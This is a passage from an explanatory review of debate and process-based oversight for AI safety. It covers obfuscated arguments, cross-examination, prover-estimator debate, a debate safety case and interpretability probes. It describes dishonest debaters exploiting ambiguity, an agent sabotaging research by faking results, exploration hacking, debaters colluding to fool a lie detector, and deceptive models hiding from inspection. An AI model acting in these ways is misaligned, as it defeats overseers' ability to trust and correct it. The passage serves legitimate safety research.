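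Claims in ordinary language are harder to divide cleanly than ranges of numbers. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people at OpenAI in which the dishonest side often escaped by being ambiguous. In one example, again about primes, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two counts can be added, but the second is wrong because only 7 is left. A dishonest debater can wait to see which part its opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that protects that part.

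Cross-examination removes this advantage. The developers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose its definition accordingly. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent knows which part to challenge, and if they don't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. This is simple with models, but in their experiments with people, Barnes and colleagues could only approximate it, for example by returning to an earlier round and replaying the debate.

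In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. The proponent must in effect commit to the whole proof at the start, because the opponent can question a saved copy of the proponent about any part of it. Training might still be unstable. A debater gains by surprising its opponent, but the opponent is a copy of the same model, and the debater must stay consistent with its own saved copies. Barnes and colleagues think the formal game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

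### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that neither debater can locate.

Suppose a proponent gives an argument with a hundred steps, all of which must be true for its conclusion to follow. One step is false, but neither debater can identify it. The opponent may be certain on other grounds that the conclusion is wrong, but the rules require it to challenge a particular step. It can only guess, so it will lose 99 debates out of 100, and training will reward the false argument.

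The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a dishonest opponent can also claim that a correct hundred-step argument contains an error it can't locate. The judge would see almost the same debate whether the argument was correct or flawed, and in almost every case the debate would end with a step that turns out to be true. Checking all hundred steps would settle the matter, but then the debate would have saved no work.

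An argument is safer if its conclusion can still hold when some of its steps are false. If the conclusion of a 100-step argument could be wrong only when at least 20 steps were false, checking ten steps at random would find a false one about 90% of the time when the conclusion is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent that could always tell which could find the factors by repeated halving, as in the debate about 49. A real judge could easily spot this trick after learning that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. But for every physics question they were studying, Barnes and Christiano found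 obfuscated arguments that were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

Such arguments can arise by accident. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. An argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, implied that the distances would differ. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, since it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the mistake. A debater can also build obfuscated arguments on purpose. It picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process until it has enough false assumptions to support its answer.

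The complexity results become much weaker once the debaters are limited to polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can then trust only conclusions in the class MA, which have proofs short enough for a randomized polynomial-time algorithm to check. Many things that experts know lack such a proof, at least in terms a layperson could follow. For example, an expert may be right to feel 90% confident because of concepts and intuitions built up over years.

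A difference between an argument and the debater's own reasons for its belief is not enough to show that the argument is obfuscated, because an honest expert may also have to replace an intuition with a long explicit argument that played no part in forming the intuition. If neither network represents which step is false, looking at the activations would not reveal it. The activations might still show that both networks represent the conclusion as false, which would help a judge who was allowed to take that into account.

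### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the proponent write out the entire argument, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater's work and the judge's are limited. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. A procedure with T steps may consult the oracle many times, for instance to decide whether each of a hundred studies has a serious flaw.

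The proponent carries out the procedure and records the result of every step. The opponent checks the record and points to a mistake. With cross-examination, the judge can check only the disputed step, and the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with T. The honest debater needs about T log T steps of computation and wins even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

In the hundred-step case, the opponent would read every step and find the false one. It could do this because each step would be simple enough for a person to judge, and the theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. This form of debate doesn't require the written reasoning to be faithful to how the model reached its answer, because a proof can be correct even if the model found the answer by intuition and wrote the proof afterwards.

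People disagree about many questions of judgement, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the proponent is a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning. It excludes a study because of its methods and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree that the study is flawed. If the opponent objects, the judge asks raters, and the proponent wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

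Small errors in these predictions can add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore assumes that the procedure is K-Lipschitz, which means that if no individual probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ. Errors of one percentage point in every judgement move the final probability by less than two points when K is 2, but could reverse the answer when K is 100. The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K², so the method saves human effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T. The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating them can make the result more reliable.

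"A fixed number of judgements" may still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take millions of judgements even when K is 1. The theorem describes how the number of judgements scales with the length of the procedure, and a developer would need a version that requires far fewer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their protocols can also be seen as a form of process feedback. The overseer rewards an answer because it came from a process she would endorse, and the opposing debater tells her which step to inspect. She must still judge that step correctly. If human raters share a mistaken belief, the debaters do best by agreeing with it. Another limitation is that a powerful model might solve a problem quickly using its own concepts, while an argument in steps that people could judge would be too long for anyone to write.

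*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and studies how a single model could prove to a weak judge that it had carried out such a procedure correctly. This requires further assumptions, for example that a few wrong human judgements would not change the outcome.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, lets the debaters expand only the part of an argument that they dispute. It aims to stop rewarding obfuscation without making anyone write out the whole argument. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in the original main theorem.

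One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, continuing until they reach one that a person can judge. In each round, the prover's reward depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities differ from its previous ones in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, the human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

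The estimator can now defeat the hundred-step argument without finding its flaw. It estimates that exactly one step is false and that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates imply that the conclusion doesn't follow. The prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know where the false step is either. Whichever step it picks, the judge will probably find that step true. The estimator gave that step a 99% chance of being true, so the error is only one percentage point and the prover earns almost nothing.

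However, a dishonest estimator could give the same numbers when all hundred steps were true, and an honest prover would then also earn almost nothing. The method can reward an honest argument only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the hundred-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 100.

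An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can do much better. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. The conclusion would change only if at least ten of those 40 were wrong. Spread evenly, ten errors amount to a 25% chance of error in each supporting study, so ρ is 4. In a code review, a prover could make its argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion about whether the code is safe doesn't depend on any single test.

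Under the main theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of rounds. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can hold its average reward to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin. A dishonest prover must therefore answer nearly every question correctly to earn as much as an honest one. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. When q is 10, 2³ᑫ exceeds a billion, so the prover can offer only a few subclaims at a time.

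The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. A prover that can't, or that can't find a stable argument, may lose even when its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the method less useful but doesn't threaten safety, because the method errs towards rejecting claims. However, the proof shows only that dishonesty loses on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy has to be adapted to the prover it faces.

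### The cost of fragile arguments

Three of the researchers who found and corrected the error later developed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the proponent states an answer to every subclaim. The opponent then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the proponent loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

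The opponent picks each subclaim with probability proportional to a weight. It chooses the weights so that their sum is as small as possible while every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the argument's sensitivity, ρ, which plays the same role as ρ in prover-estimator debate. If the proponent's conclusion is false, correcting the proponent's false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The opponent therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

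For the 60 studies, the opponent gives each of the 40 supporting studies a weight of 1/10, which makes ρ equal to 4. Each debate then has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false conclusion, and eleven debates together have about a 96% chance. In the hundred-step argument, every step needs a weight of 1. It would take 299 random debates to have a 95% chance of finding the false step, while reading the whole argument once would take 100 checks.

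The savings are greater when each subclaim has subclaims of its own. If each claim has 60 subclaims, three levels produce 216,000 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false answer. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question separately. Both are improvements on prover-estimator debate.

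Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions, because the number of questions must grow at least as fast as ρᵈ. Better rules alone therefore can't make the fragile hundred-step argument practical to check. That would require knowing something else about the problem or giving the judge another source of evidence. The proof allows the checker to exchange any messages with the proponent, but it doesn't consider reliable evidence of what the proponent knows, which interpretability might one day supply.

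### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

All these theorems concern whether a judge can recognise a correct answer when the debaters play well. They don't show that training will teach a model to find such answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection. Earlier work usually assumed that debaters knew how the judge would respond to each argument. In the paper's version, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict at a time, and they are never told the correct answers.

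In one example, the environment asks the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The proponent chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If it uses the decisive argument, the judge always returns the correct answer. If it uses the weak one, the judge returns whichever answer the opponent names. The proponent makes its first choice at random, so it has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It changes its choice only after losing, so if the opponent always agrees with the wrong answer, the proponent will win every round and give that answer forever.

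An opponent has an obvious reason to object instead, but the usual measure of its performance, the number of losses it would suffer in the worst case, does not capture this. In the worst case, the proponent has the correct answer and the decisive argument, so every opponent loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. Under this measure, the best opponent always objects, and the proponent makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

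In another example, debaters who each try to win answer half the questions wrong in the worst case, even under the new measure, while debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge knows make at most one mistake. Cooperation is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If cooperating debaters could learn a task with at most d mistakes from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. When models are given the answers directly, a few wrong ones do much less damage.

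Lechner and colleagues built these examples to show what can go wrong, and a language model starts debate training already knowing a lot about what people find convincing, so the results don't show that real training will fail in these ways. However, they show that a proof about the best possible debaters leaves open whether training can produce them.

Lechner and colleagues also think AI systems will probably surpass people more by learning facts about the world that people haven't than by solving problems that take enormous amounts of computation. In the interview with Filan, Barnes raised the related concern that a model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data, which a judge could not check without going through the data too. Debate is best suited to knowledge that a model can justify step by step.

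### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute outlined what one might look like for a model trained by debate. In their scenario, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research by faking results.

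The argument is that debate training makes the agent answer correctly most of the time, that further training keeps its error rate low while it works, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. It relies on these assumptions:

- The models must not hold back during training. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Two copies might, for example, never use a counterargument that they would prefer people not to learn.
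- Training must come close to the best strategies for the game as a whole, and not settle on strategies that merely can't be improved by small changes.
- The debate protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments from winning.
- The arguments must be stable enough that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion.
- Human judges, and any model trained to imitate them, must be right often enough and must not share systematic errors that debaters could exploit.
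- The company must keep training the agent on its current work, so that its behaviour doesn't drift when its tasks change.
- The setting must be low-stakes, meaning that the agent would need many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm.

To see what the last assumption requires, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions before each reset and makes mistakes in at most 0.1% of them, or two actions. If successful sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions, the company can tolerate these two even if the agent chooses the worst moments for them. The calculation fails if the agent can coordinate its errors across resets, or if a single action can do the damage.

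The protocols published since then have made the assumption about obfuscated arguments easier to satisfy, but only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case of this kind, and they knew of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking. A model that has stopped improving may have found the best strategy, or it may be avoiding a better one, and its debates could look the same either way. They suggest, among other things, using interpretability to tell which is more likely.

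## Proposals to let debaters and judges look inside the model

Buhl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to check a model after debate training. Other researchers have proposed building it into the debate itself, so that the debaters or the judge see more than the text of the debate. They supported these proposals with arguments but did not test them.

### Sharing activations between debaters

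Irving and colleagues compare debate with chess and Go, in which both players see the whole board but neither sees what the other is thinking. This wouldn't matter to players with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything that follows from a position. Real players can't, so one may notice something the other misses. They therefore suggest giving each debater the activations its opponent computed on earlier turns, which makes the two debaters one agent competing against itself.

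Arbital objected to showing an overseer a model's thoughts because the overseer couldn't read them. Here the reader is a copy of the model, and training can teach it to use the model's internal numbers even if no human knows what they mean.

The debaters must receive these activations as constants. To see why, call the first debater Alice and the second Bob. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the final score and traces back how much each earlier number contributed to it. Let h stand for Alice's activations, which depend on the weights θ, and suppose that Bob's reply b depends on h. If backpropagation could run through Bob's reply into Alice's turn, the update to the weights would include, in simplified form, the term

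∂R/∂b × ∂b/∂h × ∂h/∂θ,

where R is Alice's reward. This term measures how a change in Alice's activations could make Bob reply badly, even if Alice's words stayed the same. Training would follow it, and the activations would turn into a way of sabotaging Bob. Treating h as a constant sets the last factor to zero. Bob can still learn to read h, but training no longer adjusts h because of its effect on Bob.

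This blocks only the direct route. If some of Alice's statements tend to come with activations that are of little use to Bob, she will win more often with those statements, and ordinary reward will make them more common.

In the code review, Alice argues that line 41 is harmless because the website strips out everything except digits. Suppose the network represented the line as unsafe while writing that sentence. Bob receives the activations and can learn to detect this. Irving and colleagues expected shared activations to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Whether Bob can refute this one depends on what else the activations contain. If they include the fact that the phone app skips the check, Bob can mention it and the judge can open the file. But they may contain only a general signal of danger, learned from thousands of similar flaws in the training data. Bob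 would then know that Alice's claim was insincere but have no fact to offer the judge. Bob could accuse Alice of lying, but the judge can't see the activations, and Bob would have the same incentive to accuse an honest opponent.

Sharing activations therefore informs the opponent rather than the overseer. It doesn't change the theorems, since they already assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues hoped it would help training by making good approximations to the best play easier to learn.

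### Letting the judge see the evidence

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a version of debate in which the debaters get transparency tools (methods for examining a network's internals) and can win by showing the judge signs of deceptive or dangerous thinking in their opponent. Hubinger combines this with cross-examination, so one debater (Bob) can inspect the saved copy of the other (Alice) from any earlier point in the debate.

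Hubinger separates two ways training can go wrong. The objective may be bad, so that even a model that pursued it perfectly would do harm. Or the objective may be good, but training may produce a model that pursues something else. The rules of debate address the first problem, and the tools for looking inside the model address the second. For example, a model might argue honestly throughout training only because this helps it reach deployment, where it could pursue another goal. Its arguments would look the same as those of a model that was honest for better reasons.

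In the code review, Bob would run a tool on the saved copy of Alice that wrote the sentence about digits, and show the judge that a pattern associated with exploitable code was active at line 41. Even if the judge had never heard of the phone app, they would have a reason to distrust Alice's reassurance and ask which other programs use that line. If the judge can believe the tool's reading, Bob no longer needs a fact about the code.

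A simpler scheme would reward both debaters whenever a lie detector found no lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because they had no prior definition of honesty and because, in a game that was no longer zero-sum, the debaters could collude on statements that were consistent but false. A lie detector would supply a rough definition of honesty, but both debaters would gain by fooling it together, whereas in Hubinger's version each still gains by exposing the other.

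### Marking doubtful claims

Shah and colleagues suggest two uses of interpretability in oversight. One is the confidence flag already described for scoring steps, which a judge could also use. In the debate over line 41, a tool might mark Alice's sentence about the website as doubtful, and the judge could then ask about it even if Bob never brought it up. The tool wouldn't need to be as reliable as in Hubinger's proposal, because a mistaken flag would waste a few minutes of the judge's time, whereas a false accusation could make an honest debater lose.

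They also suggest that debaters could use interpretability to argue that an opponent is lying to or misleading the judge. Misleading is harder to detect. Alice's sentence about the website is true, and a detector that checked only whether she believed it would not flag it. The judge is misled because Alice leaves out the phone app. To show this, Bob would need evidence that the network represented the danger, and would have to compare that evidence with what Alice chose to mention.

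Shah and colleagues also describe what such a tool would need. It doesn't have to be very reliable, but it must keep working under training, or the debaters may learn to break it. It should be efficient, because developers would run it on many examples. It should also cover a wide range of subjects, so they lean towards methods that don't need people to specify in advance what to look for.

Shah and colleagues' comparison of techniques suggests that this combination is hard to find. Probes take little compute but usually work only on material like their training examples. Dictionary learning covers far more ground but takes much more compute. Developers can also have a language model describe what each pattern in the activations stands for. This takes little compute and applies broadly, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues did not think such descriptions were reliable enough to depend on.

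### Arguing for the wrong side

Lie detection is awkward to use in a debate that requires one side to argue for the wrong answer. Hubinger's second debater must defend the second most probable option, so it makes arguments it doesn't believe. More recent protocols have the same feature. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes judge instructions under which Alice wins if its original answer is correct and Bob wins if it is incorrect. When Alice is right, Bob can therefore win only if the judge makes a mistake.

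A lie detector will flag such a Bob as not believing its attack. This is weak evidence about Bob's intentions, just as a closing speech is weak evidence about a defence lawyer's. Suppose 1,000 debates involve 2,000 debaters, and one debater in each argues against its own belief. A detector that flags 95% of these debaters and 5% of the others will raise 950 + 50 = 1,000 alarms. If ten of the debaters were misleading the judge for some purpose beyond winning, the judge would have to find them among about 1,000 flags, nearly all of which resulted from the rules of the debate.

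The alarms would still give the judge evidence about the code. Alice and Bob are copies of one network and usually assess the code the same way, so an alarm when Alice calls it safe suggests that the network assesses it as unsafe. Suppose the network is right about 90% of such questions and the detector reads its assessment correctly 95% of the time. A judge who always ruled against the flagged side would be right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases whatever the debaters said, so there would be no point in holding the debate.

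Following the detector's alarms would also do the most harm where debate could help most, in cases where the network itself is wrong. If the network wrongly classifies line 41 as safe, Bob, the copy assigned to attack it, may search harder and find the phone app. But if his activations still lean towards "safe", the detector will flag him for telling the truth.

The original rules avoid part of this problem. Each debater picks its own answer, and the two may pick the same one, so a Bob that agrees with Alice can say so. An alarm would then be stronger grounds for suspicion, although a debater that is free to agree may look less hard for flaws it doesn't expect to find. Irving and colleagues also describe a variant that uses a new pair of agents for each pair of statements. An agent that enters at the seventh step gains nothing by defending a lie told at the second. But the judge must then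 score each pair of statements separately, which may be much harder than scoring the whole debate, just as an amateur watching Go can easily see who won but not which moves were mistakes.

Hubinger suggests checking whether a debater is myopic per episode, meaning that it cares only about the current debate, rather than whether it is lying. A myopic Bob might deceive the judge about line 41 to win, but would not lose on purpose so that the company would later deploy a model Bob favoured. A tool that could verify myopia would therefore rule out this more dangerous kind of deception while allowing the kind the game requires. However, the tool would have to measure how far ahead a model's aims reach, which is different from detecting whether the model believes a sentence, and Hubinger expects myopia to be difficult to enforce.

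### Examples to learn from

Debaters would also have to learn to use the tools. Hubinger points out that they need to find out how to inspect another model, that doing so can win debates, and what bad behaviour to look for. Training could teach this by rewarding debaters for catching deception, but only if other models are deceiving. Developers would therefore seem to need deceptive models for training, even though they are trying to avoid creating them.

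Debates with assigned sides produce many statements that the speaker disbelieves, but a detector trained on them might learn to recognise a network following an instruction to argue one side, and then miss one that deceives without being told to. Developers could instead train small models to deceive in a contained setting, but those models may represent deception differently from a model that began deceiving unprompted. This worry is practical, because earlier researchers mostly trained simple probes to detect a fairly narrow class of deception, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception.

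Once a model is deceptive, it may try to hide its deception from inspection tools, so Hubinger argues that inspection should be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears. But the debaters may not yet be skilled at inspection at that stage.

### Readings a judge can trust

Some questions come with more material than a judge can look at, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, provided those parts can't be falsified. The judge needs to see some evidence because two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. The same condition applies to activations. If Bob reported the tool's output in its own words, the judge could only weigh one model's word against another's. Software under the judge's control would have to record the activations and run the tool, and Bob would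 only say where to look.

A genuine reading can still mislead if Bob chooses which one to show. Suppose Alice is honest and each reading has a 5% chance of being a false alarm. If Bob can choose from 40 independent combinations of probe and layer, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The rules would have to specify in advance which reading Bob can use, or require that the judge see all 40.

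Alice might accept the reading but dispute its meaning. If Bob says the active pattern marks exploitable code and Alice says it marks untidy code, they could settle this by running the network on tidy code with a known flaw and on untidy code without one. The judge could see which prediction came true without understanding the pattern. Irving and colleagues hope for something similar in mathematics, where a judge who knows no category theory could still check that a disputed statement follows from three others that both sides accept. They expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether one debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical without the other pointing out the flaw. With activations, both debaters might also share a mistaken view of what a pattern means, so neither would dispute it.

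How much a judge should trust current tools depends heavily on the task. *Telling FIBS* describes mixed results from comparisons of methods that read activations with monitors that read only text. Probes did as well as or better than text-only monitors in several studies, including one on models that lie in response to unsafe requests. But access to internals did not help an AI agent audit other models for misalignment. Earlier probes also failed on a model with a hidden goal, though probes trained in the new study worked very well in that setting. A judge would therefore want to know whether anyone had tested Bob's tool on the kind of deception Bob alleges.

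### When neither debater can find the flaw

In their simplest form, all of these proposals fail against an obfuscated argument, because neither network represents which step is false. Confidence flags don't help either, because the network may be 99% confident in every step.

The network's confidence in the conclusion could be more useful. If an argument had a hundred independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct, they would support the conclusion with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a reliable probe showed that the network's confidence in the conclusion was only 2%, the network would evidently contain other information against the conclusion. For an honest argument of the same length, the probe might show 97%. The judge could then distinguish two debates with almost identical transcripts.

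However, the judge would accept the answer because the network represents it as true, not because anyone had checked the argument. If the network was wrong, the probe would confirm the error. Barnes and Christiano foresaw that when an important decision has no argument small or robust enough to check, people would have to either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws or learn to trust what the model has picked up from its training data.

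They also describe a less hopeless case, in which the debaters would notice any flaw but can't convince the judge that they would. The judge then doesn't know whether the opponent's failure to find a mistake means anything. Evidence that the network reliably represents errors in this kind of argument would make that failure informative. Developers could get some of this evidence without looking inside the model, by planting mistakes in similar arguments and counting how many the opponent finds. If it found 49 out of 50, its failure to find a mistake in a new argument would be good evidence that there isn't one, unless natural mistakes are harder to spot than planted ones.

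### Nanda's case and Segerie's doubts

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later contributed to the Google DeepMind paper, collected 19 arguments for such research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Two directly concern oversight. The first is that people could use interpretability to train models to do "the right things for the right reasons". The second is that, when models help supervise other models, interpretability could be used to check at each step that the system is aligned. A small discussion group ranked the first idea eighth and the second fifth, and ranked building interpretability tools directly into training thirteenth. Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff.

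Nanda doubted that interpretability tools would keep working if they were used in training, but was more hopeful about using them to inspect a finished model. A model normally gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a deceptive model that was impossible to catch from its outputs might be easy to catch from its activations. Nanda compared this to a person who knows that aliens are reading their mind but has no idea how to think a deceptive thought the aliens couldn't detect. Others in the group disagreed, because they thought a model might learn to act on habit and avoid incriminating thoughts, whereas using the tools early in training might prevent it from becoming deceptive at all.

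Nanda's reason for hope doesn't apply to Hubinger's debates, where a debater gets feedback on its thoughts because it loses when its opponent finds incriminating activations. A flag that only directs the judge's attention still affects who wins, so it exerts some pressure, though less. If Nanda is right, developers should keep some tools out of the debates and use them only to check the model afterwards.

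In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, another AI safety researcher, argued against nearly every item on the list. Segerie thought that whatever people want to use interpretability for, other methods would probably work better, and considered process-based training a more direct way to improve human feedback. Segerie accepted that checking alignment at every step would improve oversight, but thought nobody had explained what such a check would consist of. Segerie also thought human feedback has other problems that transparency would not solve.

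One of Segerie's objections, that a pattern in the activations is not dangerous in itself, applies to Bob's evidence. A network with a pattern for guns may just be good at recognising guns. Any competent reviewer's network should have a pattern for exploitable code, and it should be active at line 41. An honest Alice who considered the danger but wrongly concluded that the website removes it might show the same activity as a dishonest one. Bob would have to show what the network did with the information, and a probe alone can't show that.

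Segerie also borrowed a point from Hubinger, that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at any given moment. A model that would betray its developers if it got the chance may have no plan to do so while it debates invoices, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. In that case, even a perfect reading of the model's activations during the debate would show no sign of deception.

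Segerie preferred to steer towards models that do their important reasoning in plain language, where people can monitor it. That would reduce the need for internal evidence, but only if the models keep writing down the reasoning that matters. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that without reliable ways to detect deception, developers can't trust evaluations to show how a model is really inclined to behave.

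Nanda later acknowledged Segerie's criticism, largely agreed with two replies to it, and stood by the modest claim that interpretability can help in many ways. Part of the criticism is now out of date. Segerie noted that nobody was publicly known to use interpretability in leading commercial models, but *Telling FIBS* describes probes in production systems.

Segerie's main challenge, to show that looking inside the model beats the alternatives, is harder to answer. A judge could ask a fresh copy of the model to list every program that calls line 41, and would probably learn about the phone app without a probe. Reading the activations would add most if the copy also left out the phone app, because the judge would then have no sign in the text that the list was incomplete.

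## Training experiments with feedback on reasoning steps

Segerie thought process-based training would improve human feedback more directly than interpretability would. Researchers have tested such training since 2022. Their experiments bear on whether feedback on reasoning steps makes models more accurate and, separately, whether it makes them safer by discouraging them from earning reward in ways their overseers would reject. Nearly all the evidence concerns accuracy in mathematics, where answers are easy to check and misleading people would earn a model little extra reward.

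### Grade-school word problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

In the most outcome-based condition, the model was given five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and then trained on those that ended in the right number, regardless of their reasoning steps. In the most process-based condition, it learned to imitate human-written step-by-step solutions.

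Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. The process reward model learned to predict whether all the steps so far were correct. Its labels came from people who marked the first major mistake, if any, in each of 1,560 solutions. The researchers used both reward models to choose among 96 finished solutions to each test problem and, in some conditions, to train the language model further.

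The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 correctly answered problems per model to estimate how often a correct answer came with at least one faulty step.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
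| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The human-written steps made little difference to final answers, and they required hundreds of words or symbols per problem, while the outcome condition needed only a number. The reasoning differed much more. In a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, a model trained on final answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct two-day total of 12.

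The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy, because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because a network learns to recognise a sound step more easily than to work out the answer. When they used an outcome reward model to train the model that had seen only five worked examples, the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human labels for steps.

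They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. In mathematics, bad steps seldom lead to right answers, but a system rewarded for satisfying users may do well because it manipulates them. Even in mathematics, bad steps seem to lead to right answers more often than they assumed, since by later estimates a quarter or more of a small model's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

The drop in faulty reasoning matters in itself, because a tutor should show pupils fewer bad derivations. Like Ought, Uesato and colleagues also argue that process feedback is safer because it gives a model no reason to tamper with how people measure results. They couldn't test this, because word problems give a model nothing to tamper with.

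### Competition problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) revisited the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from a collection called MATH, one step per line. People labelled each step as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance valid but subtly misleading.

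To avoid wasting the labellers' time on obvious mistakes, the researchers selected solutions that their current process reward model rated highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The model must have scored at least one step in each of these solutions incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions selected this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions. The final training set contained 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

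The process reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Four steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.60 give a score of about 0.55, so a single doubtful step can rule a solution out. Length also lowers the score, since twenty steps at 0.97 each give about 0.54.

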